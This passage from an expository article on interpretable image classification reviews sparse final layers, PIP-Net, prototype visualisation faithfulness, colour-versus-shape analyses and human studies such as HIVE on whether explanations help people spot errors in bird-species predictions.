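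The L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't set to zero, so they understate how strongly each concept is associated with the class. The crown's weight, for example, drops from 2.0 to 1.5 although nothing is wrong with the evidence for it. Refitting the nonzero weights without the penalty would undo the shrinkage.

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so researchers usually fit a series of models with different values of λ, called a regularisation path. In the example with L1 alone, every weight is zero when λ is 2 or more. The crown's weight becomes nonzero when λ drops below 2, the wing's below 0.9, the breast's below 0.3 and the branch's below 0.2. Researchers can then choose the sparsest model that is still accurate enough.

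Correlated concepts make the weights harder to interpret. Suppose two prototypes show the same wing and always have identical scores. The prediction depends only on the sum of their two weights, and the L1 penalty is the same whether the weights are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5. The squared part of the elastic net penalty is smaller for the even split, since 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1². A zero weight in an L1 model is therefore weak evidence that a concept doesn't matter, because the model may be using a near-copy of it. Copies are common in prototype models, as the three wings of ProtoPNet's Florida jay showed.

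### From 2,048 features to a few dozen

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, applied the elastic net to classifiers not designed to be interpretable. They froze a trained network and replaced only its last layer. Their main example is an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which represents each image as 2,048 numbers called deep features. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so the original last layer has more than two million weights.

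Existing elastic-net software struggled at this scale even with a single value of λ. Wong and colleagues wrote a solver that works through the series of λ values using variance-reduced gradient steps, a refinement of stochastic gradient descent that needs fewer steps on such problems. It computes a whole path for ImageNet in hours on one graphics processor. From each path they took the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, this layer used 20 to 30 features per class.

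They then measured each layer's accuracy with only the ten features that had the largest weights for each class, and with only the remaining features.

| Features used | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.03% | 72.24% |
| Ten with the largest weights | 58.46% | 69.78% |
| All except those ten | 55.22% | 10.84% |

The sparse layer lowers accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The second and third rows matter more for understanding the model. The dense layer is almost as accurate without its ten highest-weighted features as it is with only those ten, so looking only at those ten misses much of what the model uses. In the sparse layer, the top ten features account for nearly all of the accuracy. Janusz and colleagues found the same dependence on many features in 2026, when they reduced *ProtoQuant* to ten codes per species.

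The result was less clear-cut for other models that Wong and colleagues tested. In a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images, the sparse layer was 59.99% accurate with all its features but 45.82% accurate with only the top ten, so it also relied considerably on the others. On a set of ten types of scene, the dense layer was about as accurate with its top ten features (83.6%) as with all of them (83.3%), while the sparse layer reached only 77.4%. The dense layer also reached 81.2% without its top ten, so either group of features was nearly enough to match its full accuracy.

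### Whether people could predict the sparse model

Wong and colleagues also ran a simulation study, in which people try to predict a model's output from its explanation. They recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each task showed five features that the layer used for one class, with their weights, but not the name of the class. The pictures of the features came from standard techniques that either synthesise an image to activate a feature strongly or mark the regions of real images that activate it. Annotators picked which of three photographs best matched the features, and their answer counted as correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class.

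Over about 1,000 tasks, annotators were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The result held whether or not the photograph the model scored highest belonged to the class, so annotators weren't just recognising an object and assuming the model had done the same.

This large difference has two possible causes, which the study doesn't separate. The features in the sparse layer may be easier to understand. Five features also make up much more of a sum with 20 to 30 terms than of one with 2,048, so even equally clear pictures would reveal more about the sparse model. Annotators only matched photographs to pictures of features. They didn't have to work out whether a strong match on one feature outweighed weaker matches on two others, which may be necessary to tell two sparrows apart.

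Wong and colleagues then used the sparse layers to look for errors in models. The deep features in their design have no fixed picture or name, which is a weakness for the two-step argument and one that prototype models try to avoid. The team acknowledges that pictures of the features in standard vision networks are often hard to make out, so the examples in their main text come from the network trained to resist misleading changes.

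### A scoring sheet without minus signs

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) combined a sparse layer with prototypes and trained them together. At each image location, the prototype scores add up to one. The model takes each prototype's highest score over all locations as its presence score, between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and training pushes these scores towards 0 or 1. The last layer multiplies the presence scores by weights that are never negative.

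Every row on PIP-Net's scoring sheet therefore counts in favour of a species. Chen and colleagues discourage reasoning from what a bird is not, and PIP-Net's design rules it out. Species can also share a prototype, so a striped wing that appears on a dozen species needs only one prototype, with a weight for each species.

Getting most of these weights down to zero required a change in the training calculation. Softmax, the usual formula for turning class totals into probabilities, raises *e* to each total and divides each result by the sum of the results. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, three classes have totals of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, which softmax turns into 0.5%, 98.3% and 1.2%. If the second class is the right one, the loss is already close to zero, so training does little to remove irrelevant weights that contribute to the other two totals.

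During training they therefore replace each total *t* with log(*t*² + 1) before applying softmax. A total of zero stays at zero. The three probabilities become 4.8%, 84.6% and 10.6%, so removing those weights would still lower the loss noticeably. After training, the model goes back to the plain weighted sum, so a person doesn't have to deal with the logarithm.

With ConvNeXt-Tiny as the underlying network, this left 99.3% of the weights at zero, and accuracy was 84.3%. With 768 possible prototypes and 200 species, roughly 1,100 of 153,600 weights remain, or five to six per species. An average CUB photograph contained ten prototypes with a positive weight for some species, and four of them had a positive weight for the predicted species. For ProtoPNet, Nauta and colleagues put the first of these numbers at 2,000.

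Most people can add up four rows in their heads. The average of ten rows is slightly above the old estimate of short-term memory's limit, seven items plus or minus two, but a person who only wants to see the evidence for the predicted bird can ignore six of them.

Nonnegative weights also make it possible for the model to abstain. If no prototype is present, every class total is close to zero, and the model can decline to answer instead of choosing the least unlikely class. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a PIP-Net trained on 37 breeds of cat and dog. They set the thresholds so that the model accepted 95% of pet photographs. It then accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs as pets. A classifier that reports only softmax probabilities cannot show in a comparable way that nothing matched, because those probabilities always add up to one.

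### How many scores are enough to settle a prediction

Nauta and colleagues count the rows that contribute to a prediction. Soria and colleagues also count the rows a person needs to know to be certain of the prediction, whatever the other rows contain. They do this for five types of prototype model by extending a method called abductive latent explanations. In the sense used in logic, an abductive explanation is a set of facts from which the model's prediction must follow.

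The simplest procedure lists prototypes one at a time, from highest score to lowest. At each stage, every unlisted prototype must score between the lowest possible value, which is zero for ProtoPNet, and the last score on the list. For each rival class, the procedure gives every unlisted prototype whichever of these two extremes hurts the predicted class most relative to that rival. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the list is long enough. Otherwise, the procedure adds the next prototype and tries again.

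The woodpecker example shows why such lists become long. If its three printed scores were the highest in the model, and we ignore the small weights between prototypes and other species, it would get at least 16.929 points from those three rows. But a rival could have ten unlisted prototypes that each score just under 3.890, which would give it almost 38.9 points with weights of 1. The list therefore has to continue, adding lower-scoring prototypes that are moderately similar and come from many other species.

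Soria and colleagues report the following averages for CUB. The number after each ± shows how much the length varied between images.

| Model | Accuracy | Scores needed to guarantee the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 |
| ProtoPNet with bell-shaped prototypes | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 |

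ProtoPNet's original recommendation was to show a person about ten prototypes. Ten may describe the most important evidence, but proving the prediction takes about thirty times as many on average. PIP-Net's list is much closer to a length that a person could read. The variation in the number of scores it needs is twice the average, which suggests that most photographs need only a few scores and a minority need very many.

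Soria and colleagues conclude that models with sparse, non-negative last layers are easier to verify formally. The results for birds support this, but a comparison on photographs of cats and dogs does not. PIP-Net's shortest lists there averaged 30 scores, while TesNet needed 4.4% of its prototypes, or about 16 if it had ten per breed, as in its usual design. TesNet doesn't restrict its weights in this way, so sparsity is at most one of several things that shorten the list.

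The counts also depend on the method of proof. For PIP-Net, Soria and colleagues tried a second procedure that starts with every prototype that has a positive weight for the predicted class and assumes that any unlisted prototype has the maximum score of 1. With the same trained model on CUB, this procedure needed 28.1% of the prototypes, compared with 2.3% for the sorted list. The table gives the number of scores sufficient for a particular proof, and a different proof might need fewer.

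### A short list of the wrong concepts

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) describe a warning from Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, that large sets of concepts can make a concept bottleneck model unintelligible and that users prefer a handful per explanation. Designers responded by making their models sparse. A short list of concepts can still be a bad explanation, so Panousis and Marcos examine whether the remaining concepts are in the picture.

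The named concepts come from CUB, a dataset in which annotators marked 312 attributes, such as "wing color black", on each photograph. The concept scores come either from a predictor trained on these annotations or from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, which compares the photograph with the name of each attribute. CLIP needs no annotations, but its scores for these attributes were close to random.

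The models in this study have a trained switch for each concept, which turns it on or off separately for each photograph, whereas Wong's solver and PIP-Net set *weights* to zero once, for all images. Panousis and Marcos compare three ways of training the switches. One uses an L1 penalty. Another uses L0, which penalises the number of active concepts directly and must be approximated because a count can't be adjusted in small steps. The third treats each switch as a random event with a learned probability (a Bernoulli variable).

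Their measure, Clarity, combines three numbers between 0 and 1: sparsity (the share of concepts switched off), precision (the share of active concepts that annotators also marked) and accuracy. It is the harmonic mean of the three:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts. The table shows four of the models on CUB, with sparsity converted into the average number of active concepts.

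| Model | Accuracy | Active concepts | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 61.7% | 20 | 65% | 0.63 |
| Trained predictor with Bernoulli switches | 77.5% | 11 | 54% | 0.72 |
| CLIP scores with L0 switches | 83.2% | 51 | 15% | 0.33 |
| Label-Free CBM (sparse weights) | 70.1% | 12 | 17% | 0.35 |

The most accurate of these models has the lowest precision: annotators did not mark about 43 of its 51 active concepts. The Label-Free CBM lists about as many concepts as the model with Bernoulli switches, but only about two of its twelve match the annotations. Panousis and Marcos point out that its designers built it for much larger sets of concepts, so this test may be unfair to it. Even so, someone who saw only its accuracy and the length of its list could easily take it for an interpretable model.

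In the first two rows, the Bernoulli switches raised accuracy by about 16 points over the standard model but lowered precision by about 11, a trade-off that the highest Clarity score doesn't show. The switches are also hard to check because a learned calculation sets them from CLIP's internal description of the image. A person can see which concepts are on the list but can't follow why others were left off.

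Panousis and Marcos then tested how people reacted to the lists. Fifty participants each saw 30 images, along with the active concepts for each image and the points each concept added to or subtracted from the prediction. They rated how likely the model was to have classified the image correctly, on a five-point scale from almost surely wrong to almost surely right. A model's trust score was its average rating.

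Trust had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone. Its correlations with sparsity (0.63) and accuracy (−0.47) were not statistically significant. The p-values imply that each correlation is based on only eight models, which is too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. The contrast between precision and sparsity is more informative. Participants seem to have trusted lists of concepts that fitted the picture, but they didn't reliably trust a list more because it was short.

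The trust score is also an average rating, so it doesn't measure whether participants gave higher ratings to the images that a model had classified correctly. If anything, participants trusted the more accurate models less. That may be a reasonable reaction to explanations full of wrong concepts, but it doesn't show that the trusted explanations helped anyone catch an error.

### When adding up points is too simple

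Every model so far adds up its concepts, which assumes that each concept is worth the same number of points whatever else is in the picture. This assumption fails for some classes. In a toy problem from Nauta and colleagues, two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog in the picture, and a sum handles this easily by giving points for either. The assumption would fail if the children were happy with a sun or a dog but not both.

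Let *d* be the lead of "happy" over "sad" when neither is present, and let the sun add *u* to it and the dog add *v*. The rule requires that

- *d* < 0 (neither)
- *d* + *u* > 0 (sun only)
- *d* + *v* > 0 (dog only)
- *d* + *u* + *v* < 0 (both)

Adding the second and third lines gives 2*d* + *u* + *v* > 0, but adding the first and fourth gives 2*d* + *u* + *v* < 0. They can't both be true, so no choice of weights works, however many training images there are.

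A linear layer without negative weights can still tell two species apart when one of them is distinguished only by a missing feature. Suppose two species of bird are black, and one also has a red patch on its wing. The model can give the plain species 1.2 points for a black body, and the other species 1 point for the body and 0.5 for the patch. A bird with the patch then scores 1.5 for the patched species and 1.2 for the plain one, while a bird without it scores 1 for the patched species and still 1.2 for the plain one. Both predictions are right, but a person reading the weights would think that a black body is better evidence for the plain species, when the real difference is the missing patch.

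Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that PIP-Net registers whether a prototype is present but not how many times it occurs, so it may not suit data in which classes differ only in that number. An example would be a disease graded by its number of lesions. Like ProtoPNet, PIP-Net keeps only each prototype's highest score, which discards the count before the linear layer sums the scores.

One remedy is to replace the linear layer with a decision tree, which checks one prototype at a time and uses the result to choose the next. The dog can then count for or against "happy" depending on the sun. ProtoTree, an earlier model that uses a decision tree, reached 82.2% accuracy on CUB in the comparison by Nauta and colleagues. It used an average of 8.3 of its 202 prototypes per prediction, so a tree can be about as short to follow as PIP-Net's sheet.

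The other remedy is to keep the sum and add a concept for the combination, such as "sun and dog together". With enough such concepts, a sum can represent any rule about which concepts are present, and a network trained end to end may learn them even if no one intended it. The sheet stays short, but the difficult part of the decision moves into the feature extraction step. A person then has to recognise from a few image patches that a prototype stands for a combination, which the arithmetic does not show.

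## How a person checks what a prototype has detected

To check one row of ProtoPNet's scoring sheet, a person compares the new photograph with the prototype's patch and the training photograph it came from. A rectangle on the new photograph marks the area that best matches the prototype. She also has the heat map and the similarity score. In the row for the red-bellied woodpecker's head, the rectangle should enclose the bird's head, and the prototype should show the head of another red-bellied woodpecker.

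The person checking a prototype has to decide three things. The first is whether the rectangle contains something she can recognise, because she can't confirm a concept in a blur of leaves and feathers. The second is whether it contains the same thing as the prototype patch. A wing matched with a head fails, even if the score is high. The third is whether that thing is relevant to the species. Two patches of bark may look alike and still be poor evidence for a woodpecker. She can make the first two decisions by looking, but the third takes some knowledge of birds.

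A person can't tell from the score what a prototype has detected. Every photograph has a region that best matches each prototype, so the software could draw a rectangle for "woodpecker's head" on a picture of a chair.

### One detection or the whole prototype

Someone who agrees that a prototype has detected a woodpecker's head has checked one detection in one photograph. To find out what the prototype detects in general, she can look at the patches nearest to it, meaning those that score highest against it, across the whole dataset. In three examples from Chen and colleagues, the nearest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses for one prototype, yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers for another, and gulls' feet for the third. They report that a prototype's nearest patches generally share a meaning.

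Prototypes do less well on a stricter measure called consistency. It uses CUB's annotations of where each bird's parts are, and counts a prototype as consistent if its matched region contains the same part in at least 80% of the photographs of its species in which that part is visible. Carmichael and colleagues list a consistency of 24.9% for ProtoPNet and 63.1% for TesNet. They call the measure imperfect, partly because it uses a fixed window of 72 by 72 pixels for every network. Both findings can be true, because the nearest patches are only a prototype's best matches. A prototype whose ten best matches are all heads may match wings or branches in more ordinary photographs, where its score still counts towards the total.

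Even the patches that best match a prototype sometimes show different concepts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of PIP-Net often come across such prototypes, and proposes a way to split them into their separate concepts.

Checking whole prototypes takes more work at the start, but a person has to do it only once for each trained model. At ten patches per prototype, she would look at 20,000 patches for ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes and about 2,000 patches for ProtoPool's 202.

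### How the software draws the rectangle

To draw the rectangle, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 activation map to the size of the photograph, 224 by 224 pixels. It uses cubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves between the 49 values. It then finds the 95th percentile of the enlarged map, the value that only the top 5% of pixels reach, and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses those pixels. The software applies the same rule to the training photograph to produce the picture of the prototype.

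Five per cent of the photograph is about 2,500 pixels. If they formed a square, it would be 50 pixels wide, or about one and a half grid cells. But if the head and the tail have almost equal scores, the top pixels may lie in both places, and the rectangle then stretches from one to the other and encloses most of the bird. ProtoTree, the model that uses a decision tree, avoids this by setting every score except the highest to zero before enlarging the map.

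The percentile is also relative to each map, so even a poor match gets a rectangle. The enlarged map has about a thousand coloured pixels for every score the model computed, so it looks much more detailed than it is. Carmichael and colleagues warn that the map's smoothness leads non-experts to believe the method has estimated the importance of each pixel.

### Pixels outside the rectangle

Enlarging the grid assumes that a cell in its top right corner describes only the top right corner of the photograph. The pixels that can affect a cell are called its receptive field. With one layer of filters three pixels wide, the field is a 3 by 3 square. A second such layer widens it to 5 by 5, and a third to 7 by 7. Layers that shrink the grid make the field grow faster. Carmichael and colleagues found that in most of the networks used for prototype models, the average receptive field was the entire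 photograph. VGG-19 had the smallest, at about 70% of the photograph. They question whether it is fair to tell a person that about 5% of the image contributed to a score.

They also object that nothing in the procedure ensures that the grid lines up with the photograph. If a network swapped the rows and columns of its grid, ProtoPNet would make exactly the same predictions, because it uses only the highest score, not its position, but the rectangle would be in the wrong place.

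A receptive field contains every pixel that can affect a match, but many of those pixels may have almost no effect. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by blacking out pixels. They ranked the pixels of a photograph by their supposed importance to a match, removed the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to 2%, and recorded what fraction of the similarity score remained at the same grid location. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly.

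They compared the enlarged activation map with two methods that trace the score back through the network. SmoothGrads estimates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly and averages the result over noisy copies of the photograph. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) divides the score among the numbers in the layer below and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The table gives the average fraction of the score that remained on test photographs for models built on ResNet-50. Lower values mean a better ranking.

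| Model and photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged map did little better than a random choice of pixels. The methods' results were closer for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because the bird fills most of a cropped photograph, so even an imprecise map is likely to mark part of it. The test somewhat underrates ProtoPNet's display, because the display's rectangle covers at least 5% of the image and may include important pixels outside the top 2% that the test uses.

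Xu-Darme and colleagues then extended the deletion to 10% of the image, using PRP on the prototypes' own training photographs. With ResNet-50, blacking out less than 2% of the pixels removed 80% of a ProtoPNet prototype's score. It took about 7% with VGG-19 or with ProtoTree. So a score can depend mainly on a small area even when the receptive field is the whole photograph. The rest of the photograph may still matter, since a match may need both the head and something behind it. A black patch is also unlike anything in the training photographs, so the network may react to it unexpectedly.

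A poor display can lead a person to reject a good match. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. Judged by the enlarged map, 51.9% of ProtoTree's matches on test photographs were irrelevant, but only 0.5% were when judged by PRP. A person who trusted the rectangles would have concluded that half of the matches were to the background. For a ProtoPNet built on VGG-19, switching to PRP lowered the figure only from 23.3% to 16.6%, which suggests that this model did rely on background in many cases. A poor display can also lead a person to accept a bad match. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the paper, cites earlier work in which ProtoPNet's display hid the model's reliance on an irrelevant mark in the images.

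Some later studies have stopped using the enlarged map. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) displays prototypes with PRP because enlargement assumes that the network preserves spatial information. But PRP is a separate procedure applied to a finished model, much like the post-hoc explanations that Rudin criticises, so the person checking the prototype has to trust that procedure as well.

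### Networks that limit what a cell can draw on

Carmichael and colleagues change the network instead. Their model, PIXPNET, takes its grid from an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller, and an algorithm works out exactly which pixels can affect each cell. The display marks the area those pixels cover. In the heat map, each pixel gets the highest score of any cell whose receptive field includes it. PIXPNET also replaces ProtoPNet's weighted sum with a plain sum of each species' ten scores.

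To test the heat maps, they started with an image of random noise and restored the photograph's pixels in order of importance according to the heat map. They recorded the share of pixels needed to recover the original similarity score. The table compares their map with the enlarged one on uncropped CUB photographs.

| Network | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, PIXPNET's map | Pixels needed, enlarged map |
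|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

PIXPNET's map also did better than PRP on both networks used to compare them. With a shortened ResNet-50, PRP had to restore every pixel to recover the score, while PIXPNET's map had to restore 72.8% and the enlarged map 97.8%. PRP did worse here than the enlarged map, which it had beaten in Xu-Darme's test. Xu-Darme's test deletes a few pixels, which rewards a method for finding the most important ones, whereas restoring pixels until the score returns rewards it for finding all that matter.

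Carmichael and colleagues describe PIXPNET as the only prototype network that truly localises to parts of objects. That can't apply to their most accurate version, which reached 81.8% accuracy, because its average receptive field is 100% of the photograph. Reducing the field to about a tenth of the photograph lowers accuracy to 75.3%. This is close to the 75.7% reached by the best of the three single ProtoPNets that Chen and colleagues trained on full photographs, so the restriction need not make a model less accurate than the original design.

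With the smallest fields, a person can be certain that nothing outside a particular area affected the score, but she doesn't know which pixels inside it did. The area averages about 4,900 pixels, equivalent to a square 70 pixels wide, which is roughly the size of a part.

This remedy doesn't carry over easily to vision transformers, whose patches all exchange information. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two photographs in which the strongest activations of a transformer-based ProtoPNet were mostly outside the bird. A person can't tell from the pictures alone whether the model used the background or the heat map was misplaced. *ProtoMask* (2025) describes the same uncertainty about ProtoPNet's scattered heat maps and reduces it by confining the visualisation to one segmented part of the object, such as the head. Its masks don't consistently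 mark smaller parts, so a person may learn that the head mattered but not whether it was the beak or the crown.

### Colour, shape or texture

Even a perfectly placed rectangle doesn't show whether a match depends on colour, shape or texture. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) try to find out by altering the photograph and measuring how the score changes.

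One method makes five altered versions of each photograph. One has shifted hues, one has paler colours (lower saturation) and one has lower contrast. Another is bent along a wave to distort shapes, and the last is put through a noise filter that weakens texture by smoothing fine detail but keeps outlines. The method adjusts the strength of the changes so that each type moves the photographs equally far in latent space on average. Otherwise hue might seem more important than texture only because the hue change was larger.

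The importance of a characteristic for one photograph is the original similarity score minus the score for the altered photograph, at the same grid location. Its importance for the prototype as a whole is the average over all the training photographs, weighted by their original scores. Suppose shifting the hue lowers the score from 6 to 3 in a photograph that contains the part, and leaves it at 0.5 in one that doesn't. The plain average is 1.5, but the weighted average is (3 × 6 + 0 × 0.5) / 6.5, or about 2.8. Without the weights, the many photographs that lack the part would make every characteristic look unimportant.

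Nauta and colleagues applied this to a ProtoPNet that was 78.3% accurate on CUB. Saturation and contrast influenced most prototypes only moderately, while the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely. Some prototypes matched something other than what a person would guess. One showed red webbed feet, but its score depended mainly on hue and hardly on shape. The highest-scoring photographs from other species confirmed that it matched red feet, webbed or not. Another showed a red eye but responded to the dark and light stripes around it, so a bird with black eyes could match it well.

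A person who looked only at the original patch would have accepted both prototypes but misnamed what they detect. These are selected examples, though, and the rest can't be checked against known answers because nobody has a list of what each prototype really responds to. Nauta and colleagues also conclude from a statistical test that the importance scores don't differ between training and test photographs, but the very small p-values they report would normally indicate a difference. And the characteristics aren't fully separate, since smoothing away texture can slightly alter shape.

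Unlike every heat map, the method doesn't depend on putting the rectangle in the right place, because it alters the whole photograph. Elhadri and colleagues recommend controlled changes of this kind as faithful to the model. They contrast these changes with captions from a vision-language model, such as "a bird's head with orange and blue coloring", which describe what that model finds in the patch rather than what the classifier used.

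### Several examples of one prototype

A person who knows that hue matters still doesn't know *which* hue. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead gives her several examples of each prototype and lets her work out what they have in common. Its method, ProtoConcepts, replaces the prototype's single point in latent space with a ball. The model gives every patch inside the ball the same similarity score, so the software can display any training patch there as the prototype. Showing the patches nearest to an ordinary prototype is different, because the model gives those patches different scores.

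ProtoConcepts has no projection step, because a ball doesn't need to coincide with a patch. Instead, training encourages the balls to contain several patches. ProtoPNet's cluster cost depends on the closest prototype of the correct species, whereas the ProtoConcepts version draws up to ten of those prototypes towards each photograph. A penalty on the radius keeps the balls small. After training, Ma and colleagues remove any ball that contains no training patch, since nobody could see what it stands for.

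Replacing points with balls had little effect on ProtoPNet's accuracy, which went from 78.0% to 77.9% on VGG-19, rose from 80.1% to 80.7% on DenseNet-161, and stayed at 78.0% on ResNet-152. The size of the balls mattered more. In a version of ProtoPool with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 balls with patches in them, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.5% after the empty ones were removed. With a radius of 4.5, 188 balls remained and accuracy stayed at 85.2%. With a radius of 5.0, all 202 remained, but Ma and colleagues warn that balls that are too large take in patches with little in common.

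One example is a male ruby-throated hummingbird. ProtoPNet shows a single patch with a red throat, so a person would naturally take the red throat as the concept. ProtoConcepts shows several patches, some with red throats and some with grey, which suggests that the prototype represents the grey head and the area where it meets the white breast. In a user study, participants who saw ProtoConcepts explanations identified the model's predicted class 62.1% of the time, compared with 51.5% for ProtoPNet and 50% for guessing.

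More examples help only if they differ in some of the features the prototype might be detecting. Ten heads from one species will usually share their colour, shape and texture, so the person still can't tell which of these the prototype detects. The hummingbird example works because the throats vary within the species. She can learn more from prototypes shared between species. In another example, the patches come from orchard orioles and eastern towhees, which both have black heads and slender beaks but differ in other ways.

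### Separate scores for colour

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from shape and texture within the model, so nobody has to infer afterwards which of them a prototype has detected. One branch of the network receives the photograph in greyscale, so it can use only shape and texture. The other receives a tiny version of the photograph, with one pixel per grid location, and processes each pixel separately, so it can use only colour. At each location, the model multiplies the two branches' scores, both between 0 and 1. It keeps the highest product for each prototype and averages these over a species' prototypes. The most accurate version has twelve prototypes per species.

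A person can therefore see that a bird's head matches a prototype at, say, 0.9 for shape and texture but only 0.2 for colour, which gives a product of 0.18. The display pairs grey patches with a bar of the matching colours. LucidPPN also uses a separate network that divides birds into parts, and trains each species' prototypes to follow the same order of parts. If the fourth prototype is the belly for one species, it is the belly for every species, so a person can compare the bellies of two similar birds.

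LucidPPN was less accurate than PIP-Net on birds (81.5% against 84.3%) and dogs (79.4% against 80.8%), but more accurate on cars (91.6% against 88.2%) and flowers (95.0% against 91.8%). The separate branches also make it possible to measure how much colour adds to accuracy. On cars, colour added nothing to the 91.7% that the grey branch achieved alone, which makes sense because one model of car comes in many colours. On birds, colour raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.8%.

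Pach and colleagues then rotated the hues of the bird photographs without changing their apparent brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, so its prototypes depended heavily on colour, though a person couldn't tell how heavily from its patches. LucidPPN fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, while its grey branch stayed at 80.3%. Colour had added less than two points to the full model's accuracy on the original photographs, but changing the hues lowered it by about ten, probably because a colour score near zero cancels even an excellent match in shape. LucidPPN still combines shape and texture in a single score, so a person looking at a barred wing can't tell whether the match depends on the bars or the outline.

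## What studies with people have found

A person can pass the visual check and still accept a wrong prediction. For example, they may recognise a prototype as a barred wing and agree that the marked part of the new photograph also shows one, although the bird belongs to another species with a very similar wing. Recognising the concept, agreeing with the match and catching the error are separate outcomes, but studies often treat success at one as evidence of the others. The simulation studies by Wong and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues measured another outcome, whether people could predict a model's output, while Panousis and Marcos measured trust.

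### Accepting right and wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first large test of whether people can use such explanations to notice errors, in *HIVE*. They knew of no earlier human studies of the interpretable image classifiers they tested. The 2022 conference version covers 19 studies with 50 participants each, or 950 in all. Most participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, knew little about machine learning. The studies tested two prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two methods that explain a prediction with a heat map, GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM computes its map from an ordinary trained network, while BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small image regions.

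In a ProtoPNet study by Kim and colleagues, each participant saw ten bird photographs, without knowing which five the model had classified correctly. The researchers replaced the species names with labels such as "Species 90" so that participants couldn't use their knowledge of birds. For each photograph, participants saw the prototypes of the predicted species, the training photographs they came from, and the regions the model had matched with the prototypes. They rated how similar each prototype and its matched region looked, then how confident they were, on a four-point scale, that the prediction was right or wrong. The researchers counted the upper two points as acceptance.

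Participants accepted 73.2% of the model's correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. The gap of about 20 points means that the explanations, or something else on the screen, gave them some idea of when the model was wrong. The model was 79.9% accurate, so out of 1,000 photographs it would classify 799 correctly and 201 wrongly. At the acceptance rates above, people would accept roughly 585 correct predictions and 108 wrong ones. About 84% of the predictions they accepted would be right, compared with 80% if they accepted everything. They would catch 93 errors but also reject 214 correct predictions.

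Kim and colleagues call the tendency to accept explained predictions confirmation bias. Their design can't show that the explanations caused it, because no group judged the same predictions without an explanation. Participants may have assumed that the model was usually right. Their average confidence in ProtoPNet's wrong predictions was 2.4, just below the neutral 2.5, so they seem to have been undecided rather than convinced. With ProtoTree, the averages were 2.8 for correct predictions and 2.7 for wrong ones. Participants leaned towards accepting both, and they did no better than chance at telling them apart.

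The supplementary material for *HIVE* gives comparable figures for heat maps on bird photographs. In some of these studies, participants also saw three example photographs of the predicted species.

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| GradCAM with example photographs | 83.2% | 63.2% | 20.0 |
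| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| BagNet with example photographs | 83.6% | 55.6% | 28.0 |

Adding example photographs to GradCAM widened its gap from 5 points to 20, about the same as ProtoPNet's. ProtoPNet's display always includes photographs of the predicted species, because each prototype is shown within the training photograph it came from. Participants who saw it may therefore have compared whole birds, in which case the matched parts added little. The studies used different models and photographs and had only 50 participants each, so the table only makes this explanation plausible.

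Wrong predictions are also hard to catch because they tend to be convincing. When ProtoPNet confuses two sparrow species, it has usually found parts of one that resemble parts of the other, and a person looking at the same parts will often see the resemblance too. She can judge the match correctly and still miss the error, because to notice it she would have to know which other feature separates the species, and that feature may not be among the prototypes on her screen.

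### Choosing among four species

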